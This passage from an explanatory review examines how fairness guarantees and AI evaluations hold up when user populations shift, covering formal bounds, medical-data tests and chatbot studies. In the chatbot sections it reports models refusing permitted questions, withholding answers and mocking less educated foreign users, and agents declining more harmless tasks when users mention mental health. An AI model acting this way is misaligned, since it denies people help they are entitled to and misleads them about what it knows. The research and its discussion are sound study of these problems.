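Suppose that three quarters of the ill men in the original data had advanced disease, and that the model flags 90% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones, which averages to the 80% above. If the extra ill men come from a screening campaign, so that half of all ill men are now early cases, the model flags only 70% of ill men, and equalized odds fails by 10 points. Doctors know this as the spectrum effect in diagnostic tests, though here it occurs in only one group. A new scanner, or a change in how doctors record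 symptoms, could also break equalized odds.

If the assumption holds, the hospital can estimate the new prevalence without diagnosing anyone. If the model flags 45% of men, the prevalence among men must be (0.45 − 0.10)/0.70 = 50%. One of Asiaee and Aryan's two estimation methods works this way. The hospital can then reset each group's threshold to restore demographic parity. If the assumption fails, the estimate will be wrong, and the hospital won't be able to tell from the calculation. In the screening-campaign case, the model would flag 40% of men, and the hospital would infer a prevalence of 43% when it was really 50%.

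Asiaee and Aryan tested their formulas on artificial data and on the Adult dataset, about 48,000 US census records used to predict income. On the artificial data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every size of shift, while the demographic-parity gap rose from almost zero to over 0.2. These experiments confirm the algebra but can't show how often real populations satisfy the assumption, because the researchers resampled the data to satisfy it.

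The tests are more informative about the side effects of repair. In one Adult experiment, where 15% of one sex and 40% of the other had high incomes, the uncorrected model had a demographic-parity gap of 18.9 points. Resetting the thresholds cut the gap to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On the artificial data, the same repair raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15, so a developer who restores one guarantee may break another.

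### How far a violation can grow

A developer who can't predict the new prevalence may still be able to cap how far it will move. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, turn such caps into a limit on unfairness. This is a worst-case bound like those for a single rate, applied to the difference between groups. For two groups whose prevalence changes by at most B(men) and B(women),

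new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + B(men) × |men's TPR − FPR| + B(women) × |women's TPR − FPR|

If the hospital is confident that prevalence will move by no more than 20 percentage points in either group, the demographic parity gap can grow from zero to at most 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 28 percentage points. It reaches 28 only if the disease rises to 50% in one group and falls to 10% in the other. If prevalence rises by 20 points in both, the gap stays at zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores direction and so overstates how much the gap can grow when prevalence moves the same way in both groups. They also point out that greater accuracy makes a model's demographic parity more sensitive to changes in prevalence, because a more accurate model has a larger difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates.

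They derive another bound for changes in the inputs. Give each possible record a weight ω, equal to how common it is in the group now divided by how common it was before. These are the same weights an evaluator uses to reweight an old test. A group's flag rate changes by the covariance between the weights and the model's decisions, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So if β is the group's old flag rate,

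change in flag rate ≤ √(β(1 − β) × variance of ω)

The parity gap can grow by at most the sum of this quantity over the two groups. Suppose that the kinds of record that make up half of men's records become 20% more common, and the rest become 20% less common. The variance of ω is then 0.04, and with β = 31% the bound for men is 9.2 points. The largest possible change is 6.2 points, which would require every flagged man to be in the half that grew. The factor β(1 − β) is largest at β = 50%, so the bound is largest for groups in which the model flags about half the people.

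A developer using either bound needs a separate cap for each group and some assurance about which kind of shift will occur. Chen and colleagues warn that applying one bound after the other can't handle a compound shift unless the developer also knows something about the population in between.

They compared the bounds with real changes in about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and they measured the parity gap between women and men. They applied classifiers trained on one state to another state in the same year, and classifiers trained on 2014 data to 2018 data from the same state. States differed mainly in inputs such as race and working hours, while the changes over time were mainly in how many people earned more than $50,000.

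For the changes over time, the bound overestimated the growth in the parity gap but stayed within the same order of magnitude. Between states, the demographic-parity bound was useful for only some of the decision thresholds tested. That is a reasonable result for a worst-case method whose assumptions held only roughly. However, the test was done in hindsight, and a developer in 2014 would have had to guess the caps.

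### When only the group shares change

Demographic shift is harmless, as the table lists it, only if the groups whose shares change are the ones being compared. Say the hospital's model flags 20% of patients under 60 and 50% of older ones, regardless of sex. If half the men and half the women are over 60, it flags 35% of each. Now suppose a clinic for elderly women closes and its patients transfer to the hospital, so that 80% of the women are over 60. The model then flags 44% of women, and the parity gap is 9 points, even though its flag rate for each combination of age and sex is unchanged. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 survey, similarly warns that a classifier that is fair to some groups in the original data may not stay fair once the groups' shares change.

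Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, developed Shifty, a family of training algorithms designed to produce a model that meets a chosen fairness constraint with high confidence after the shares change. The developer doesn't need data from the new population, but does need a range for each share. If the hospital expects between 40% and 80% of its women to be over 60, the guarantee has to hold at the worst point in that range, which here is 80%. The guarantee also assumes that the people within each narrow group stay the same.

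Attempts to replicate this work had mixed results. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code and found that Shifty reliably kept its fairness guarantee, but they could not verify the claim that the guarantee does not reduce accuracy. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) published another replication in ReScience C with the prefix "¬Re", which the journal uses for failed replications.

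A recent proposal makes stability the definition of fairness. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, start from the overall rate at which a model gives positive decisions. If it approves a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share s of the population, then

overall rate = r₀ + s × (r₁ − r₀)

If a model's approval rate within each of two groups stays fixed, its overall approval rate is a straight-line function of the second group's share of the population. The absolute value of the line's slope is the demographic-parity gap. In one example, a model approves 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, so the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population. A model satisfies demographic parity exactly when the line is flat. Similarly, it satisfies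 equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns true positives, when the line for the overall true-positive rate is flat.

Fairness between groups affects whether an evaluation goes out of date, because a change in the mix of users changes an overall rate only when the groups' rates differ. However, a model that approves everyone or nobody has a perfectly stable approval rate, so stability alone doesn't show that a model is good.

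Taturyan and colleagues also provide a training method, which mixes about 30 simple classifiers, each trained on a different weighting of the groups. It keeps the overall rate near a chosen target for every group share within a wide range, so the developer doesn't need to know the new shares. The guarantee holds only if the makeup of each group stays the same. They trained models on census data from California and tested them on 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method stayed closer to the target rate than the alternatives in all 11, although its rate varied somewhat between states because they differ in more than their racial shares. On the Adult data under demographic parity, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives.

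### Two tests on medical data

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They counted a prediction as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on held-out US cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

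The researchers then looked for the cause by comparing the two sets of patients one factor at a time, reweighting the data to hold the others steady, and found that every factor differed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the US. Among people of the same age and sex, the Colombian patients had more sun-related skin damage and less eczema and psoriasis. The photographs differed even among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. Among older women with one type of growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US. The data therefore met none of the assumptions under which fairness is known to transfer.

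The other test was confined to one hospital system in Boston. The model used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients in general units and applied it to patients in cardiac units. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, but more accurate for them than for others in the cardiac units, even though the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both.

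They then adjusted the model to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units, and it did so almost perfectly. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the violation of equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap between age groups grew to 11.4 points.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that equalized odds carries over, because the theorem's assumption failed. The reason for a patient's admission influenced nearly everything else in the record, and the model had no access to it. Choosing equalized odds therefore gives little protection unless the developer has grounds to expect a shift that satisfies the assumption, and those grounds are hard to establish from data. Schrouff and colleagues caution that their tests can reveal a change but can't confirm that something stayed the same, particularly in small samples.

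### How much of this applies to chatbots

Refusal is the behavior that best fits the theory, because a request has something like a true condition, which is whether the developer's policy allows it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of forbidden requests and 2% of allowed ones, from teenagers and adults alike. If forbidden requests rise from 1% to 5% of what teenagers send, the chatbot will refuse 6.4% of their requests, up from 2.9%. Its false-refusal rate for teenagers will still be 2%, the same as for adults, as long as their allowed requests are of the same kinds as before. A change in the policy would be a concept shift.

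The proviso about allowed requests is hard to satisfy. At the hospital with the office assistant, the false-refusal rate fell from 13% to 7% when clerks began asking about rotas, although the assistant itself had not changed. Unlike patients' records, which have a fixed set of fields, prompts can contain anything people type. Barrainkua and colleagues make a similar point about language applications, which have too many possible contexts to account for in training. Free text also undermines the bound that depends on the variance of ω, which, like reweighting, fails if the new users write kinds of prompts that never occurred before.

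Many fairness questions about chatbots, such as how warmly to praise a poem or which career to suggest, have no correct answer to condition on, so equalized odds and predictive parity are undefined. Demographic parity and the slope of the overall rate are still defined, since both need only a count of how often each group receives a given kind of reply. But under Schrouff and colleagues' condition, a parity gap is guaranteed to carry over to a new population only if each group's inputs keep the same distribution. For a chatbot, that means each group must keep asking for the same things in the same way.

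Operators also rarely know which group a user belongs to. Asiaee and Aryan's prevalence estimates and threshold corrections require group labels for the new population, and Asiaee and Aryan leave for future work the case where access to these labels is restricted. An operator could guess the group from names or writing style, but wrong guesses distort the comparison. Suppose two groups are the same size, the operator guesses wrong for 20% of users in each, and the errors are unrelated to the behavior. A real gap of 10 points would then look like 6. If new users' names are harder to classify and the error rate rises to 30%, the same gap would look like 4, and the operator might report an improvement. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the group, for example by adding a name or an occupation to an otherwise identical prompt.

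## Experiments that keep the question and change the user

The simplest way to assign a group is to put a short self-description in front of a question and leave the question unchanged. This gives a separate rate for each kind of user, which an evaluator can combine with any new mix of users. Much later work builds on an experiment that Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) reported in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Before each question, an imaginary user introduced themselves in a few sentences. The user's education, English proficiency and country varied, and the control condition had no introduction. A response counted as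 a refusal if the model chose none of the options.

One comparison used two pairs of introductions, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian. The introductions in each pair differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No introduction | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
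| Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's SciQ score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user but only 4 for the less educated American. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison, although in others it lost two or three points with less educated users. Country mattered much less among educated users, and Claude scored higher on TruthfulQA for educated Chinese users than with no introduction.

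Refusals followed a similar pattern. Across both tests, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and between 3.0% and 3.8% in every other condition. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2% of questions from any group, and Llama 3 less than 2%. Claude declined to tell one less educated foreign user what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered the other users correctly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending or mocking, including some that imitated broken English.

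If people like the less educated foreign users grew from 5% to 25% of all users, and everyone asked questions like these, Claude's refusal rate would rise from about 3.7% to 5.2%, while GPT-4's would stay below 0.2%. A refusal evaluation run before this change would be out of date for Claude but not for GPT-4.

The introductions are a weakness of the design. Llama 3 scored 67% on SciQ for the educated American in the table, but 89% and 90% for two other educated Americans whose introductions the researchers had adapted from real PhD students' web pages. Country and level of education were much the same, so something else in the wording must have lowered the score by more than 20 points. With only one or two introductions per type of user, the experiment can't cleanly separate a trait from the text that expresses it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written introductions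 tend toward caricature. One of the less educated users, Alexei, fishes, tinkers with old cars and describes his Russian village in broken English. He both states his background and writes in a way that suggests it, so the experiment can't show which of the two the model reacted to.

### Later models

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It tested Llama 3.3-70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, which are open-weight models that anyone can download. The prompt used one plain sentence instead of a life story to state one of 18 identities, such as a religion, an age group or a level of education.

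Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8% between identities. Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the average distance between each identity's score and the mean over all 18. On TruthfulQA, this average distance ranged from 0.9 to 1.5 points across the three models. The same calculation on the four profiles in the table above gives 3.7 points for Claude Opus and 0.4 for GPT-4. The newer models fall between these two older ones, which is not much evidence of a trend in either direction, especially as the profiles were so different. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that a model should decline, the average distance was below 1 point for all three models. The largest was 4.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge.

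Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to distinguish true answers from false ones. Its accuracy on Llama 3.3 stayed at 86 to 87% whichever identity the user stated. They conclude that a stated identity affects which answer the model gives but not what it has stored. This matters for honesty because an accuracy score can't distinguish a model that lacks the answer from one that has it and gives another. Claude Opus told some less educated users that it couldn't answer confidently, although it gave other users the right answer. That is closer to an honesty failure than a wrong answer on SciQ is, because the wrong answer may be a mistake.

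Agents built on more recent models also respond to information about the user. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, ran models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks with harmless counterparts. The agents received each task with no user description, with a description of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, or with that same description plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." A second model scored how fully the agent completed the task.

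On the harmless tasks, Opus 4.5's average score was 59.5% with no user description, 50.7% with the ordinary description and 44.6% with the disclosure. GPT-5.2's score fell from 62.3% to 55.7% to 51.9%, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 75% throughout. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose, which probably explains part of the fall in scores. The descriptions also tended to reduce completion of the malicious tasks. Yildirim calls the effects modest, and some were no longer statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

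More than half of the fall in both models came from the ordinary description. If the experiment had compared only the disclosure with no description, the whole difference would have seemed to come from the mention of mental health. The ordinary description may also matter more than the disclosure for how long an evaluation stays accurate, because agent safety tests typically supply only a task, while deployed systems often pass on a profile or remembered facts about the user. An evaluation without descriptions could then be wrong for most users, whatever group they belong to.

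How much an identity affects false refusals also varies widely between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that false refusals averaged 14.68% across models when prompts included a sociodemographic persona, well above the rate without one. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. Persona prompts usually assign the identity to the model instead of the user, so they are weaker evidence about how a model treats people.

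### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Users rarely state their race or schooling when they ask a question, but their dialect may suggest either. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested stated identity and dialect separately. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete the same 2,219 unfinished Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics in each condition. In one set of conditions, the user claimed to be a Black, Singaporean or White man who worked as a sales executive. In the other, the user stated no identity and gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard American English.

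Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White, and it rarely refused users who wrote in dialect. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words but not to dialect.

Their counts allow a simpler explanation. Out of about 2,200 prompts per condition, Gemma gave evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, to 630 when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the user wrote in AAVE, and 95 when the user wrote in standard English and claimed no identity. Writing in AAVE therefore made little difference, but stating an identity made a large one, even for the White and Singaporean profiles, which drew evasive replies to about 19% of prompts on average. When the user wrote in Singlish, evasive replies fell to 16. Only 38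 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals on policy grounds. Haq and Saldías count the rest as refusals because the user still didn't get the sentence, but a model that asks for the full prompt after receiving half a sentence may simply be confused.

A rate measured with announced profiles may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when more AAVE speakers start using a model. It may be a better guide to the effects of a memory feature that inserts a profile into every conversation, a case that Poole-Dayan and colleagues also raise.

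The way people write can still affect the quality of the responses they get. In the largest experiment on fluency, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing. The models didn't copy users' misspellings, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompt, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. An assistant would therefore give worse responses if its users became less fluent on average, even if the model stayed the same.

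In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the person asking but should keep the facts the same. They took questions from five factual test sets, removed any that either of two classifiers labeled subjective, and put self-descriptions before the rest. Their rule works for exam questions but is harder to apply to refusals, since a good answer to a question about drug doses may well depend on whether the user is a nurse.

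Researchers can also take identity cues from real conversations. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) builds its prompts from PRISM, a dataset of chats between people and language models. These cues are more natural than a scripted line of dialect but harder to interpret, because some users may have stated their identity outright, and the analysis doesn't separate them from those who only hinted at it.

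### Simulated users and real ones

A self-description changes only the start of a conversation. To test whole conversations with users a model doesn't have yet, evaluators often have a second language model play the user. Two groups of researchers checked this method on τ-bench by giving real people the instructions that the simulated customers normally receive. In this benchmark, a customer-service agent must change orders or bookings while following a company's rules.

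For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. The table's last column shows the gap between the success rates with real and simulated users, measured at each difficulty level and then averaged.

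| Participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

For speakers of standard American English, the simulation predicted the agent's average success rate almost exactly, but only because errors on different tasks canceled out. Among all US participants, the agent succeeded on 31% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and on only 39% of those it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Part of this mismatch comes from selecting tasks by their simulated results. An agent with a one-in-five chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so it probably failed some of the tasks in the first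 group by chance. Chance failures in simulation can't explain the difference between dialects, because every group of participants worked from the same pool of tasks.

The dialect gap was widest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

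GPT-4o's lower success rate with AAVE speakers may come from the agent misreading the dialect, from participants reading the task differently, or from both. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% in simulation. People misunderstood their instructions or carried them out only in part. Whatever the cause, an agent tested on simulated customers would disappoint some real customers much more than others.

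*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers had 451 people, mostly English speakers in the US, work through all 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers gave their details at once, stayed polite and rarely showed frustration. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people, apparently because those models were bad at following the role-play instructions.

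Changing the simulator's prompt has had mixed results. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which brought simulated success rates closer to those of the groups the simulator had matched worst.

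Both experiments measured whether an agent completed a task, not whether it was fair or honest. Their findings about how simulated users behave matter most for sycophancy tests that rely on them. If simulators redirect politely when a real customer would complain, such a test may put too little pressure on the model and underestimate how often it gives in.

### Testers posing as teenagers

Human testers can play the new users instead. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, did this when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the product as a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI turns these on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and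 early August, and it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Other results got worse, as Fowler (2026), who worked on the assessment, described in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. When clinicians had marked a prompt as calling for a crisis resource, ChatGPT's replies included a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% after. The share of replies that pointed the user to a particular kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. In conversations about friendship, ChatGPT was no better than before at avoiding the suggestion that it had feelings.

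The Institute kept the users and prompts as constant as it could while the system changed between rounds, so these falls must come from the product or from chance, not from an unchanged model meeting new users. The comparison can't separate the effect of teen mode from that of any other update OpenAI made to ChatGPT in those weeks. The cause matters little to anyone relying on the July figures, which a product launch aimed at teenagers made out of date within about two months.

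The tests of parental alerts show how a tester can differ from a teenager. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. The only four alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working after an account is linked, though Fowler reports failures well after that. A real teenager may have months of history on an account, so the failure rate on new accounts applies to a first disclosure on a new account but perhaps not to disclosures on older ones.

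Age detection raises the same difficulty. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually stating that they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode. OpenAI's age predictor uses the age of the account, the hours of activity and patterns of use, as well as the topics and any stated age. A tester working through a list of prompts probably isn't active at the same hours as a teenager, so the predictor might recognize real teenagers sooner. But the testers' behavior doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT failed to act on a plain statement of age.

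The prompts were chosen to cover risks, not sampled from what teenagers ask. The 23% therefore applies only to a chosen set of crisis messages, and the assessment doesn't estimate how often teenagers send such messages.

### People seeking medical advice

The most direct test is to recruit members of the public and let them write their own messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each participant received up to two scenarios, and for each one chose a course of action and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group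 that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than these users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing an action.

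Accuracy fell at two stages of the conversations, by similar amounts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less than when they saw the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Accuracy then fell by at least another 34 points because participants left the right condition out of their final answers. The models had suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking the correct ones. Small differences in wording also changed the models' advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

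Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. In some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on matching exam questions, but fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They struggled with different scenarios than people did, and their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to people's scores.

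*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a case someone has already organized and what a patient types. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In one classic study of 80 new outpatients, the referral letter and the history alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. A test built from complete scenarios leaves out this step, so its result applies to users who write like doctors.

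The trial measured whether people ended up with the right answer, not whether the model was honest with them. A participant who ignored a correct suggestion lowered the score even though the model had misled no one. Participants also had to imagine having their symptoms, and real pain or fear could make someone describe a problem either more fully or less clearly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 and consider it unclear whether newer models' higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users.

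Bean and colleagues matched each group to the UK adult population. So a clinic whose patients are mostly over 70, or mostly new to English, would need results for those patients before relying on the overall figure.

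## Experiments that keep the model and change the queries

The people in the UK medical trial all worked from the same ten scenarios. Outside an experiment, new users usually ask about different things, so evaluators also need to know how much a model's behavior depends on the request. They can find out by running one model on several sets of prompts and grading all the replies the same way.

Bouchard did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite), collecting about 25,000 responses from each model on each of five sets of prompts. Two sets came from RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark of unfinished sentences for a model to continue. One had 1,000 provocative sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations, and the other had 1,000 harmless ones. The third set asked for summaries of 1,000 everyday dialogues. The fourth had 96 prompts that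 stated an opinion about a group and asked whether the model agreed. The last had 78 pairs of openings such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". Automatic classifiers then labeled whether each response was toxic and whether it was stereotyped.

| Prompts | Toxic, GPT-4o | Toxic, all five models | Stereotyped, GPT-4o | Stereotyped, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative sentences | 18.1% | 18.1–64.5% | 8.2% | 8.2–16.2% |
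| Harmless sentences | 0.3% | 0.2–1.7% | 2.9% | 2.8–5.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.0% | 0.0–0.2% | 8.9% | 5.6–8.9% |
| Opinions about a group | 0.4% | 0.4–1.3% | 11.8% | 10.7–28.4% |
| Openings about men and women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 2.5–7.7% |

GPT-4o produced toxic text in 18% of its responses to the provocative sentences but in almost none of its dialogue summaries. Stereotyping rose from 2.9% of responses to the harmless sentences to 8.9% of the summaries. Bouchard uses these two contrasts to argue that a benchmark can overstate one risk and understate another. But the toxicity figure comes from the provocative half of RealToxicityPrompts and the stereotyping figure from the harmless half. On the provocative half, 8.2% of responses contained stereotypes, so a company that tested the model only on that half before using it for summaries would have badly overestimated toxicity but got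 stereotyping about right.

Bouchard concludes that results vary more between prompt sets than between models, which is true on average. A model's share of toxic responses differed by about 36 percentage points between its best and worst prompt sets, while the best and worst models on the same prompt set differed by about 10 points. For stereotyping, the figures were 17 and 7 points. But on the provocative sentences alone, the best and worst models were 46 points apart in toxicity, while GPT-4o varied by only 18 points across all the prompt sets. A shift toward provocative prompts would therefore raise the toxicity rate much more for Flash-Lite than for GPT-4o.

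These prompt populations are all academic datasets, and researchers built some of them to provoke the failure being measured. Bouchard expects real deployments to vary at least as much. But real traffic mixes many kinds of request, so a moderate shift in the mix would change GPT-4o's overall toxicity rate by much less than the gap between 0% and 18%.

The change in prompts may also affect the classifiers. Bouchard acknowledges that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text more often when it mentions minority groups, so prompts about these groups can raise the measured rate even if the model behaves no worse. Bouchard read the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and found no systematic mistakes, but did not measure the classifiers' error rates.

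A similar problem affects Bouchard's comparison of responses to prompts that differed only in gender. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the paired dialogue summaries scored about 0.9 for every model, while the paired continuations of "The man" and "The woman" scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Bouchard takes the lower scores as evidence that the models treat the genders differently, but two continuations of the same open-ended sentence would also differ. Unlike the name-swapping test of Eloundou and colleagues, Bouchard's measure doesn't subtract this chance variation.

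### Whether a standard test picks the right model

Changing the prompts also changed which model looked best. On the openings about men and women, GPT-4o mini had the lowest stereotyped share of the five models (2.5%) and GPT-4o the highest (7.7%). On the opinions about a group, GPT-4o mini's share was 23.0%, about twice GPT-4o's. A company that used one of these prompt sets to choose between the two models could end up with the worse one if its users' requests came to resemble the other set.

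*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the model that shows the least gender bias on standard tests also shows the least on ordinary writing tasks. The seven models it covers, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, are now several generations old.

One standard test gives the model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" is. The test measures bias by how much better the model does when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The other gives the model two words, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word is male with the probability that it is female. For the writing tasks, the researchers asked the model for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation, a short profile of an imaginary customer, and a paragraph for someone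 learning English. They covered 40 occupations, generated 30 or 64 texts for each task and occupation, and used the pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

The researchers scored the results in three ways. If m is the male share for an occupation and f is the female share, two of the scores are

skew = average of (m − f) over all occupations

neutrality = average of |m − f| over all occupations

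If a model made every worker a man in 20 stereotypically male occupations, such as carpenter, and a woman in 20 stereotypically female ones, such as nurse, its skew would be 0, which looks perfectly fair, but its neutrality score would be 1, the worst possible. The third score is the share of texts that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it.

Among the Llama 2 models, the middle size was the least biased on all three scores in the standard tests. Across the three writing tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons, while a size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a test based on bedtime stories wouldn't have predicted bias in the English lessons either.

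The experiment covered only seven models from two families, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Lum and colleagues also made up the writing prompts themselves, though they would have preferred to base them on real requests. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a model chosen for low bias on one kind of query will also be less biased than the other models on another kind.

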